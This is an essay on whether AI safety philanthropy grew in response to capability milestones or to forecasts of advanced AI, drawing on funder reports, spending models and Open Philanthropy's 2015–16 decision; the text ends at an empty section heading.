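# Did AI safety funding follow forecasts or milestones? Field-building ahead of AI capabilities

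## Who paid for early AI safety work, and three explanations of its growth

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence and to keep AI systems doing what people want. Broadly defined, it includes problems with systems already in use, such as bias, privacy and disinformation. Most of the funders below have a narrower sense in mind, which covers research and policy work on advanced AI systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Such systems might pursue goals their makers never intended or give great power to whoever controls them. Two small institutes did nearly all of this work in 2014, and philanthropists expect to put well over a billion dollars into it in 2026.

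Some funders say they started early on purpose. They thought advanced AI had a real chance of arriving within decades and knew that research fields take years to grow, so they set out to grow one before the technology existed. This practice is called anticipatory field-building. A simpler explanation fits many of the same dates. AI systems did startling things in public, people became worried, and donations rose. Distinguishing between these explanations requires careful attention to who gave what, when they decided to give it, and what they would have done otherwise.

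### The funders

The largest funder by far is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away across all its causes, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

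The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, started in 2014. Elon Musk gave it $10 million to pass on to researchers, and Fortune (2015) reported in July that 37 research groups had received shares of $7 million, with Open Philanthropy as a partner in the programme. The institute's largest donor is now the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made a very large gift in 2021. The institute's *Finances* page shows spending of $46.2 million in 2025, including $26.7 million in grants. It raised little new money that year and drew on funds that it treats as an endowment, so its spending depended a good deal on Buterin's 2021 gift.

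Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early donor to AI safety and helped found the Future of Life Institute. Since 2019 he has given mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Its evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, software combines their estimates, and Tallinn chooses how much to defer to each evaluator. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports a total of $34.33 million, above the advance estimate of $10–20 million. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about $29 million of that as going to AI.

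The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants. It began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, part of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, puts the fund's median AI safety grant at $25,000, about a tenth of Open Philanthropy's $257,000 and enough for one person to retrain or do research alone for a while. In *Closing the LTFF*, the fund's managers recall that few others made AI safety grants when it started. They are now winding it up, and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has opened.

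### How much money

In August 2015 the main recipients of AI safety funding were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that did mathematical research, and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom had written *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the danger from AI. Each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). The best funding series for the years around 2015 is in AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which adds up the budgets of organisations working explicitly on the risk from machine superintelligence. The newest total comes from *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest that lists eleven philanthropic funders individually.

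| Year | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | AI Impacts |
| 2015 | $3.3 million | AI Impacts |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | AI Impacts |
| 2017 | $10.5 million (forecast) | AI Impacts |
| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, as cited in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* |
| 2025 | about $550 million | sum of the funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* |
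| 2026 | about $1.8 billion (expected) | sum of the funders in *AI safety funder bulletin* |

These rows measure slightly different things. The early ones include rough guesses at what companies spent, and the 2019 figure covers only money from effective altruists. The last two leave out companies and governments, rely on best guesses, and count some dollars twice where one fund gives through another. The largest funder's total is also uncertain. The bulletin lists $400 million for Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety, security and field-building, up from $168 million in 2024, with over $1 billion expected in 2026.

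Still, the rough pattern holds under any reasonable correction. The total doubled about every 13 months from 2014 to 2019, and about every 19 months from 2019 to 2025, the period that includes the best-known language models. Because proportional growth was already under way before those models, the pattern is slightly harder to explain if AI news caused all the growth. However, fast growth is easier from a small base, and nearly all the dollars came in the later period.

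Annual totals can mislead about whether funding came before or after AI news, so the date to compare is when donors decided to give. Spending on AI safety doubled in 2016, the year that AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in March. But AI Impacts counts money when the work takes place, and assumes that the Future of Life Institute's grantees spent nothing in 2015 and 37% of their money in 2016. Applied to the $7 million from July 2015, that comes to about $2.6 million, most of the $3.3 million rise, and the donors had decided to give it before the match. Grant databases can err the other way, because they record a multi-year grant in the year of the award. Open Philanthropy's $11 million for a Berkeley research centre, for example, appears under 2021 but covers five years.

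### Milestones, timelines and two ways to read a forecast

A capability milestone is a publicly visible AI result that shows a new ability. The standard examples are AlphaGo's win, the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Timelines are a person's or group's probabilities for when a given level of advanced AI will arrive, and a forecast update is any change in those probabilities, whatever prompted it. Open Philanthropy's forecasts mostly concern transformative AI, which it defined in 2016 as AI that causes a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

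People usually quote timelines as a median date, the year by which the forecaster gives even odds that the AI in question will exist. For a funder that can be the wrong number. Take two invented forecasters writing in 2016:

| | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Omar | 2% | 50% | 95% |

Ruth and Omar have the same median date, 2060, but differ in their early probability, the chance they give to arrival soon (here, within 20 years). Ruth's is 15% and Omar's is 2%. Suppose a funder thinks a grant made in 2016 will do good only if transformative AI arrives by 2036, because after that other people will have done the work anyway. The grant is then worth seven and a half times as much on Ruth's numbers as on Omar's. If a milestone raises Ruth's early probability to 25% without changing her median, the grant's expected value on her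 numbers rises by two thirds, but anyone who tracks only median dates will conclude that her timelines haven't changed.

Funders have reasoned from early probabilities. In a 2024 list of its staff's writings, Open Philanthropy describes a 2016 essay by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky as arguing for a more than 10% chance by 2036.

### Three causal chains

**Milestone to money.** In a direct response, a milestone increases safety investment (money, staff time or computing power) even if nobody changes their forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. For example, a working system can give researchers something to run experiments on, which makes more projects worth funding. Press coverage can also reach donors who had never heard of AI safety.

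In a forecast-mediated response, a milestone affects funding by changing when the funder expects transformative AI to arrive. For example, GPT-3 appears, the funder concludes that transformative AI is closer than it had thought, and it raises its budget for that reason.

In anticipatory field-building, a funder starts paying for people and institutions once it judges that the early probability in a forecast is high enough to act on, without waiting for a new milestone.

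| | Direct response | Forecast-mediated response | Anticipatory field-building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | Money rises after a milestone; timelines may move before, after or never | A milestone, then a change in the funder's timelines, then money | A forecast, then money, including in years without much AI news |
| Size of the response | Grows with publicity and with how much the new system gives researchers to study | Grows with surprise: an expected result should release little money, and a disappointing stretch should shrink budgets | Depends on the early probability, the stakes and how long the field takes to grow |
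| If the milestone had not happened | No rise | No rise, unless something else had moved the timelines as far | Much the same spending |
| If the milestone had happened but timelines had stayed put | The same rise | No rise | Much the same spending |
| If the funder had given advanced AI almost no chance of arriving soon | The rise could still come | The rise would need a very large forecast update | Little or no spending in the first place |

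The row on size is important because a funder with well-thought-out timelines has already allowed for the progress it expects. If it thought in 2014 that a program would beat the Go champions around 2016, AlphaGo's win should have changed its dates very little, however many newspapers covered the match. Publicity and surprise often come together, but when a milestone brings one without the other, the size of the change in funding helps distinguish a direct response from a forecast-mediated one.

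Anticipatory field-building is hard to support as an explanation because the exact forecast hardly matters if the stakes are large enough. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the early case for AI safety rested on "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A funder willing to act on any early probability above 1% would fund the work as readily on Omar's numbers as on Ruth's. The forecast is then a necessary but small part of the explanation, since it only has to exceed a low threshold. Berger's summary is also weaker evidence than a document from the time, because he was looking back over ten years and, by Smith's account, had arrived as a global health researcher who was a bit sceptical of the organisation's interest in AI.

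The testable claim behind "no milestone needed" is only that funders did not wait for another result once the forecast existed. GiveWell noted in 2015 that many researchers saw substantial recent progress in machine learning, and any forecast made then already reflected some of that progress.

### Why the right order is not enough

A hypothetical funder has a budget of $20 million a year and a median date of 2060. In March an AI system does something that most people had thought was years away. By June the funder's median has moved to 2050. In December its board doubles the next year's budget to $40 million.

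We would expect this order of events if the new forecast led to the bigger budget, but the order proves very little. The milestone may have brought in twice as many good applications, which the board approved on their merits, as it would have done with a median forecast of 2060. In that case, the milestone changed the forecast and the budget separately. Or the board may have been carrying out an expansion plan it had adopted the year before. And if the median moved by ten years but the chance of arrival by 2036 did not change, a funder who cares about the next 20 years had no obvious reason to hurry.

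A second, otherwise similar funder might see the same milestone and receive the same surge in applications but keep its median forecast at 2060 and its early probability unchanged. If its budget rose from $20 million to $38 million, the forecast update would account for roughly $2 million of the first funder's $20 million increase, and the rest would have come anyway. If the second funder's budget rose only to $22 million, the update would account for about $18 million. Good comparisons of this sort are scarce in AI safety because one organisation supplied about 70% of the 2025 total and no other funder is of similar size.

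Other evidence can stand in for the missing comparison:

- A memo from before the decision that ties the budget to the new dates is worth more than an interview afterwards.
- A forecast update that came from a research report, with no milestone nearby, isolates the step from forecast to money. If budgets rose after it, that step is real.
- The mix of grants should change too. A funder who has come to expect advanced AI ten years sooner has reason to move money from doctoral scholarships to work that pays off within a year or two, whereas a funder who merely has more applicants does not.

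### Sudden wealth and a growing supply of people

Two other causes can produce the same patterns. One is that a donor gets rich. *Timeline of AI safety* records that high cryptocurrency prices contributed to MIRI's good fundraising year in 2017. Someone looking only at dates could have credited that year's AI research instead.

The effect of wealth from AI is harder to separate out, because the same event can raise both a donor's concern and the donor's net worth. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on the value of AI companies. If so, a milestone can raise share prices and then donations without changing anyone's mind about safety, and the order of events would be the same as in a direct response to the milestone. The amounts could become very large. The AI company Anthropic has pledged 5% of its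 shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Open Philanthropy's grants offer a partial check on whether funding grew because donors became richer. A donor who becomes richer and keeps the same priorities should give more to everything in about the same proportions, but Open Philanthropy gave a growing share to AI safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that AI safety made up about 12% of its grants up to the beginning of 2025. Dividing the $351 million for 2025 by the total of just over $1 billion that Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* gives a share of about a third. The share is on course to reach about half in 2026, with over $1 billion of an expected $2 billion. The 12% uses a narrower definition of AI safety, so the true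 increase is smaller than these figures suggest, but something specific to AI contributed to the growth as well as donors' wealth. The shares don't show whether that was a milestone, a forecast or a better set of applicants.

The other rival explanation is the number of people worth funding. A funder with plenty of money can spend it only as fast as competent researchers and organisations become available. This was a common complaint in the field's early years. AI Impacts warned in 2017 that slow hiring at new research centres would hold down total spending, and *Opportunities for individual donors in AI safety* argued a little later that donors probably had more money available than existing organisations could use. If the shortage is of people, spending rises as they finish their training, regardless of what AI systems did that year. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that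 the field grew from the equivalent of 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025.

That is an increase of about 40% a year, though, while Coefficient Giving's commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. Headcount can explain the whole rise only if each person became much more expensive. The cost per person did rise somewhat, since the organisation now encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and higher salaries. Headcount itself grew partly because ChatGPT drew people into the field and earlier grants trained others. AI Impacts expected the projects funded in 2015 to produce trained researchers whom the larger centres could hire from 2017 onwards. Part of any later rise may therefore be a delayed result of field-building done in anticipation of AI progress, even if it follows a milestone.

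Coefficient Giving's own account of its 2026 expansion includes nearly all of these causes. In August it committed $352 million, as much as in the whole of 2025. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking cites shorter timelines as one reason, and attributes them to rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and personal use of the tools. This is explicitly a forecast-mediated response. Another reason is that new donors may arrive, and organisations need time to expand, so it is better to fund them before the new money comes. This is also spending on a forecast, but one about philanthropists rather than AI. The grantmaking head also mentions a growing number of projects worth funding, and thinks most of the work would be worth doing even under long timelines. This suggests that the updated forecast affected the pace of spending more than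 the case for having a programme.

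## The argument for building a field before it is needed

If most AI safety work is worth funding even under long timelines, the reason for having a programme must predate the latest milestones. The usual argument is that research fields grow slowly and dangerous AI may arrive before a field that started late could do any good, so money given early buys more than money given late. Each of these claims faces a serious objection, and the replies affect how a funder should react when forecasts change.

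### Fields grow slowly

Open Philanthropy checked this claim against history in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017), which looked at young fields that philanthropists had tried to enlarge. Muehlhauser studied bioethics most closely. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute in 1971, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools did by 1984. When courts and government commissions took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were the available experts, and they shaped laws that still matter. Muehlhauser puts the cost at $10–20 million.

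Twenty-six thinkers met in 1938 to discuss what became neoliberal economics, and the movement cultivated academics and journalists for decades before the stagflation of the 1970s gave it an opening. Muehlhauser cautions that big business had good reason to fund those ideas, an advantage few other young movements can count on. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology stayed tiny. Their advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields, though Muehlhauser acknowledges that doubtful feasibility may fully explain why these fields failed to grow.

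These cases show that money can grow a field, but they are weaker evidence that a field must be started decades in advance. Bioethics spread from its first major institute to most medical schools in about 15 years. It also began after heart transplants and research scandals had made the need visible, so its funders were partly responding to events. Muehlhauser chose cases partly because they resembled AI safety, and he describes his conclusions as tentative.

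The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord raised a related doubt in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). One reason to start early is what he calls serial depth, meaning that some research has to happen in sequence, as a builder must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord was less sure of this reason than of any other, because the business examples he knew suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most.

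Supporters of early funding reply that a field needs people and institutions as well as results, and that these take time to develop however urgent the work is. Making the case for Open Philanthropy's programme in 2016, Karnofsky called long-term support for growing fields "necessarily slow" and thought that a philanthropist should treat a 20-year window as urgent. If AI safety had grown at the pace of bioethics, a funder who started in 2016 would have had an established field around 2031. Whether that was early enough depended on when advanced AI was forecast to arrive.

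### Advanced AI may arrive before a late start pays off

People could accept this argument without thinking that AI was close. Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance by 2036 still left most of the probability on AI arriving later or never.

The main objection to building a field early is that funders can wait for a warning. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, a 2019 interview, the economist Robin Hanson argued for waiting because he expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late and thought that money spent now had better uses. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his comparison with the year 1500, when people could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni hoped for "canaries", results that would warn that human-level AI was coming. *New article from Oren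 Etzioni* points out that such warnings help only if they leave ample time before the AI arrives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thought that people who waited for a sign everyone accepted that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was near would never get one. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did not react or report it. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. He argues that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke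 under a door, but it lets everyone know that everyone else knows, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He predicts that no AI result will ever have this effect, because people will be able to argue about what each one means.

He also doubts that anyone can tell how near a technology is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. AI researchers gave a median of 121 years when a survey asked when machines could fully automate all occupations, and 44 years when it asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those questions are close to equivalent, so the answers can't have come from a worked-out model of progress. (One commenter on the essay suggested a duller explanation for part of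 the gap: the first group had just dated a series of easier occupations, which may have pushed their last answer later.)

The prediction about disagreement has held up fairly well. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord describes informed people whose expected dates for very advanced AI range from 2026 to 2045, and an article in *Nature* that argues today's systems already count as AGI. But he also reports that over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five, a larger shift than the argument would suggest.

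The essay is less convincing as an account of funders. A couple giving away their own fortune are more like the student alone in the room than the group, since they can act without waiting for general agreement. AlphaGo also changed Yudkowsky's own view of how hard it would be to match human learning. So milestones can still prompt individual donors to act, even if no alarm ever sounds. The essay mainly argues against a plan in which everyone starts together once the danger is plain.

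Hanson could still answer that warnings can be useful without convincing everyone. If AI improves gradually, researchers will have years to study working systems before the dangerous ones arrive. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he wrote that "foom", a sudden leap to vastly superhuman AI, was still the main reason to worry in advance, and *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* agrees that the speed of the leap is a crux. But even if progress is gradual, waiting works only if the warning period is at least as long as the time a field takes to grow. Five years of clear warning would be plenty of time to hire existing experts but too little to train new ones from scratch.

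### Early money buys more than late money

Ord's 2014 essay contains the best arguments both for and against building a field before it is needed. People who work on a distant danger can't see it clearly, so they may choose the wrong danger or approach, or solve a problem that others would have solved anyway with better tools. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. But he also thought that an hour spent early on recruiting others could well produce a hundred hours of later work, and recruits can switch to whatever turns out to matter. Money invested in the stock market also grows, but he expected it to buy only twice as much labour after two or three decades.

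Ord therefore advised spending the next decade mainly on building up people and choosing a direction, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. He was arguing for building the field early, but against much of the research a young field would naturally fund. He added that some early research was still necessary, because a movement with nothing concrete to show would struggle to recruit or to win academic respect.

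Ord based his time frame on median dates. Surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. A median date leaves out the smaller chance that AI comes much sooner, which Cotton-Barratt (2015) considered in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If AI comes soon, only people already working on safety can help, so each of them matters more than if it comes late, when many others will have had time to contribute.

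He separates AI that arrives within 20 years ("soon") from AI that arrives 20 to 70 years out ("later"). The value of a little extra work on either problem is the probability of facing it times the chance that the extra work solves it. Nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how hard these problems are, so he assumes that each doubling of total work adds about the same chance of success. It follows that one more unit of work is worth less in proportion to the total. An extra researcher-year added to 100 does ten times as much as one added to 1,000. Dividing the value of work on the soon problem by the value of work on the later one gives three ratios to multiply:

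| Factor | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon ÷ probability of AI later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| How well aimed today's work is for soon ÷ for later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total work the later problem will get ÷ total work the soon problem will get | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival is estimated to be about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though early arrival is less than a quarter as likely. The inputs were guesses by five to eight people at the Future of Humanity Institute. Multiplying all the lowest guesses gives 0.12 and all the highest gives 153, so the result mainly shows that the low probability of early arrival doesn't by itself make preparing for it less valuable.

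Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost decades later. If this were the only effect, work on the later problem would be about one and a half times as valuable as work on the earlier one. Early arrival of AI makes today's effort more valuable, but it favours direct research, because a scholarship programme may take decades to produce results. The argument for field-building therefore depends on AI arriving late enough for the field to grow, but early enough that nobody else would have built it in time.

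Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, raises an objection about the same trade-off. It compares worlds in which AI does all AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers who can start immediately should probably focus on the earliest date, but that a funder trying to prevent an AI takeover has more leverage if the date is 2035. Tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in two years, and a slower transition may let funders pay for research by AI systems as well as by people. The objection counts against rushing, but it does little to weaken the case for starting a field ten or twenty years ahead, which was Open Philanthropy's position in 2016.

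### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a model to calculate how much to spend each year. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety, starting with $4 billion, and wants to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. The funder can buy research or influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows by 20% a year at first and eventually by 8.5%. Research slowly goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in about three years and gets more expensive as others compete for it. Returns diminish steeply, so doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve.

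Timelines enter at the end. The funder chooses the spending schedule that maximises

U = ∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then, and d is a discount of 2% a year, mainly for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. Saving money raises Q for late arrivals and lowers it for early ones, and p(t) determines how much each matters. The approximate shares of capital to spend each year until 2030 were:

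| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3%, so every cell in the table supports spending faster. The bottom-right value is low because a funder far from the steep part of the S-curve does better to save until it can afford to move up that part.

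The advice to spend faster is more robust than the specific rates. When Cook and Corlouer assumed that capital would grow more slowly, the best spending rate fell but stayed above the actual one. A higher discount rate or a larger starting fund raised the best rate. They also modeled a fire alarm, a final six months in which the funder knows that AGI is coming and can spend a tenth of its money. This increased expected success by 36% and raised the best rate of spending before the alarm, which weakens the case for saving in the hope of a warning.

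However, the model has about 40 adjustable inputs, many of them guesses. The best schedule was usually only 5–15% better than simply spending the investment returns. Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it largely ignores research that others would do anyway, which is a large part of Cotton-Barratt's reason for expecting late money to matter less. The starting fund was also uncertain. They derived it from an estimate of $32 billion in donors' wealth. Over half of that was Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, which disappeared about a month later.

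The table doesn't separate the effect of the median date from the effect of the probability in the early years. Spending falls as the median gets later, but the model uses a smooth curve for each forecast, so a later median also lowers the probability in the early years, whereas real forecasters can change one without the other.

### Different medians, the same budget

A simpler formula separates the two:

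V = Σ p(t) × L(t)

The value of spending a dollar on field-building now depends on how likely AI is to arrive in each future year and how much the dollar would improve the outcome if AI arrived then. The arguments of Ord and Cotton-Barratt suggest that the improvement is small if AI arrives in the next few years, largest if it arrives once a new field has had time to grow, and smaller again if it arrives so late that others would have done the work anyway.

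Ruth, the invented forecaster from 2016, gives a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and has a median of 2060. Hana agrees with Ruth's forecast up to 2036 but has a median of 2100. Suppose leverage is 2 in the first decade, 10 in the second and zero after that.

| Arrival | Leverage | Ruth's probability | Hana's probability | Value for Ruth | Value for Hana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2026 | 2 | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
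| 2027–2036 | 10 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2037–2060 | 0 | 35% | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 2061–2100 | 0 | 25% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Later or never | 0 | 25% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If each funder spends on AI safety until another dollar would do as much good elsewhere, and each doubling of the budget adds the same benefit, as in Cotton-Barratt's model, the right budget is proportional to V. If a V of 1.0 justifies $10 million a year, Ruth and Hana should both spend $11 million a year, although their medians are 40 years apart.

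The exact match depends on early work being worthless for arrivals after 2036. If leverage is 1 for arrivals between 2037 and 2060, the budgets are still close, at $14.5 million for Ruth and $12.5 million for Hana. If leverage stays at 10 until 2060, the budgets are $46 million and $26 million, and the median matters a great deal. A funder who believes that early institutions keep shaping a field for half a century, as bioethics might suggest, should therefore consider much more than the next 20 years.

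Delaney's advice in *What timelines to act on* falls between these cases. He suggests planning around the date by which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of arrival. If Ruth and Hana each spread their probability evenly within the periods in the table, that date is about 2046 for Ruth and 2060 for Hana, a much smaller gap than between their medians. Ord's 2026 essay applies the same kind of calculation to a single project, without using his median of 2038. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

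### Acting on a forecast without reacting to its changes

Suppose that Hana runs a foundation, and a startling AI result moves her median from 2100 to 2060 but leaves her probabilities up to 2036 unchanged. Her forecast now matches Ruth's. In the first version of the example, her budget should stay at $11 million because the probabilities that determine it haven't changed. The forecast is still the reason she spends anything, and she would have spent a different amount if those probabilities had been different. A historian who saw her median move 40 years without any new funding might wrongly conclude that forecasts didn't matter to her.

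A change in a forecast for the years that matter can also weaken the case for field-building. If Ruth moves five percentage points of probability from 2027–2036 to 2017–2026, her timelines get shorter, but V falls from 1.10 to 0.70 because a new field would have less time to grow. Her total budget could rise or fall, but scholarships should get a smaller share of it and direct research a larger one.

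Budgets can rise without any news. Suppose that by 2026 Ruth has seen nothing to alter her original forecast, except that transformative AI has not yet appeared. Her chance of arrival within the next 20 years is now about 26%, up from 15%, because the window has moved towards her median. With the same pattern of leverage, V rises to about 1.75, enough for a budget of $17.5 million. In practice, other funders would probably have entered by then and reduced the leverage of her money. Still, spending should grow somewhat under a fixed forecast, and observers would mistakenly attribute that growth to a milestone that happened to fall in the same years.

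This makes it harder to refute the claim that forecasts led funding, so the claim needs a test it could fail. A funder that says its grants are aimed at the possibility of advanced AI arriving early, as insiders later said of Open Philanthropy's, should change the size or mix of those grants when its estimate of that probability changes substantially. If it changes neither, and staff shortages or old commitments don't explain the delay, the funder was probably using the forecast for little more than justifying the programme's existence.

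## Open Philanthropy's decision of 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy announced in May 2016 that risks from advanced AI would be a major priority. Holden Karnofsky published the forecast he was relying on and explained what he would have done if it had been different. Later that year he described how his views had changed since 2007. These texts show that forecasts did not come first for most of this history.

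### How Karnofsky stopped being a sceptic

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from admirers of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). By 2010 he saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI (GiveWell blog, 2010), but he didn't think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

He gave his reasons at length two years later, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. The institute hoped to design an AI whose goals would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky thought that switching on such an AI would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 very able people had checked the design. He also doubted that advanced AI needed goals at all. He expected it to be a "tool" like Google Maps, which finds the best route but lets the driver decide whether to follow it, and he criticised the institute for assuming that it would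 be an "agent" that acts on its own conclusions. He was also bothered that so few experts had endorsed the institute's arguments, and he guessed that computer scientists knew of strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to publish them.

Karnofsky wondered whether AGI was close enough to matter, but he listed this among several lesser doubts and wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if those had been his only objections. He therefore needed answers to his other objections, rather than shorter timelines, to take the cause seriously.

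After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the risks of advanced AI, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss them. In January 2014 GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy, began a brief investigation and interviewed a few AI researchers. That June, Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* put AI third on a list of leading candidates, behind biosecurity and geoengineering. Berger guessed that AI would get less money than either. Karnofsky added in a note that he was considerably more enthusiastic, because the stakes could justify work with a fairly low chance of success. Neither gave a probability that advanced AI would arrive by any particular date. Berger thought that confident forecasts might be impossible, and he considered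 the listed risks over the next 50 to 100 years.

Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky's 2016 retrospective for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, describes the reaction to the book as the most dramatic update of the period. He had skimmed it before publication, thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", meaning that a powerful AI's objectives might not match human values. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none of the researchers used his argument about tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues. He concluded that the experts had no hidden rebuttal, because no academic field had really studied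 the question.

GiveWell had paused its investigation to wait for a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. An open letter followed, calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial", and its signatories included the founders of DeepMind and the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Musk's $10 million came soon after. In a March 2015 progress report, Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". The letter made Karnofsky's old theory about silent counterarguments very hard to maintain, although it didn't endorse Bostrom and Karnofsky didn't read it as an endorsement.

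Even so, Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first in March 2015 and put AI in the second tier, alongside geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and a few projects that cut across several risks. Its main worry was now that Musk's gift had already paid for the best AI projects. Karnofsky later said that the events that had convinced him might have convinced everyone else too, so that the cause stopped being neglected just as he saw the case for it.

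Nearly 300 applicants to the Future of Life Institute's grant competition asked for almost $100 million, but Musk's money would cover only about $6 million in that round. Around May 2015, after reviewing the first applications, Open Philanthropy told the institute that it planned to recommend at least $1 million, and in late June it settled on $1,186,000. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) gives three reasons. Strong proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded, the competition was the first to offer mainstream academics grants for AI safety, and rejection might have put talented applicants off the subject. The grant was field-building, but a forecast had very little to do with it. The write-up only calls it plausible that AI will match people at a wide range of tasks "sometime this century".

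GiveWell was hardly more definite in a separate report published in August 2015. It put the largest risks "probably" a couple of decades away or more, noted that some surveyed experts gave a 10% chance of human-level AI within ten years, and said it had not vetted those judgments. It still listed the timing of advanced AI as a question to investigate. By September, according to GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015), the organisation had raised the priority of AI and was considering a full-time hire.

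Karnofsky recalls that he "significantly changed" his mind during 2015 about how soon to expect transformative AI. He doesn't give his earlier estimate or the month he changed his mind, so it could have been before or after the September decision. He mentions the change late in the retrospective, together with the grant competition and a review of the field that he commissioned from Daniel Dewey, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He already believed by then that the risk was real, and he says that these developments raised the appeal of the cause "further".

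### What the forecast said

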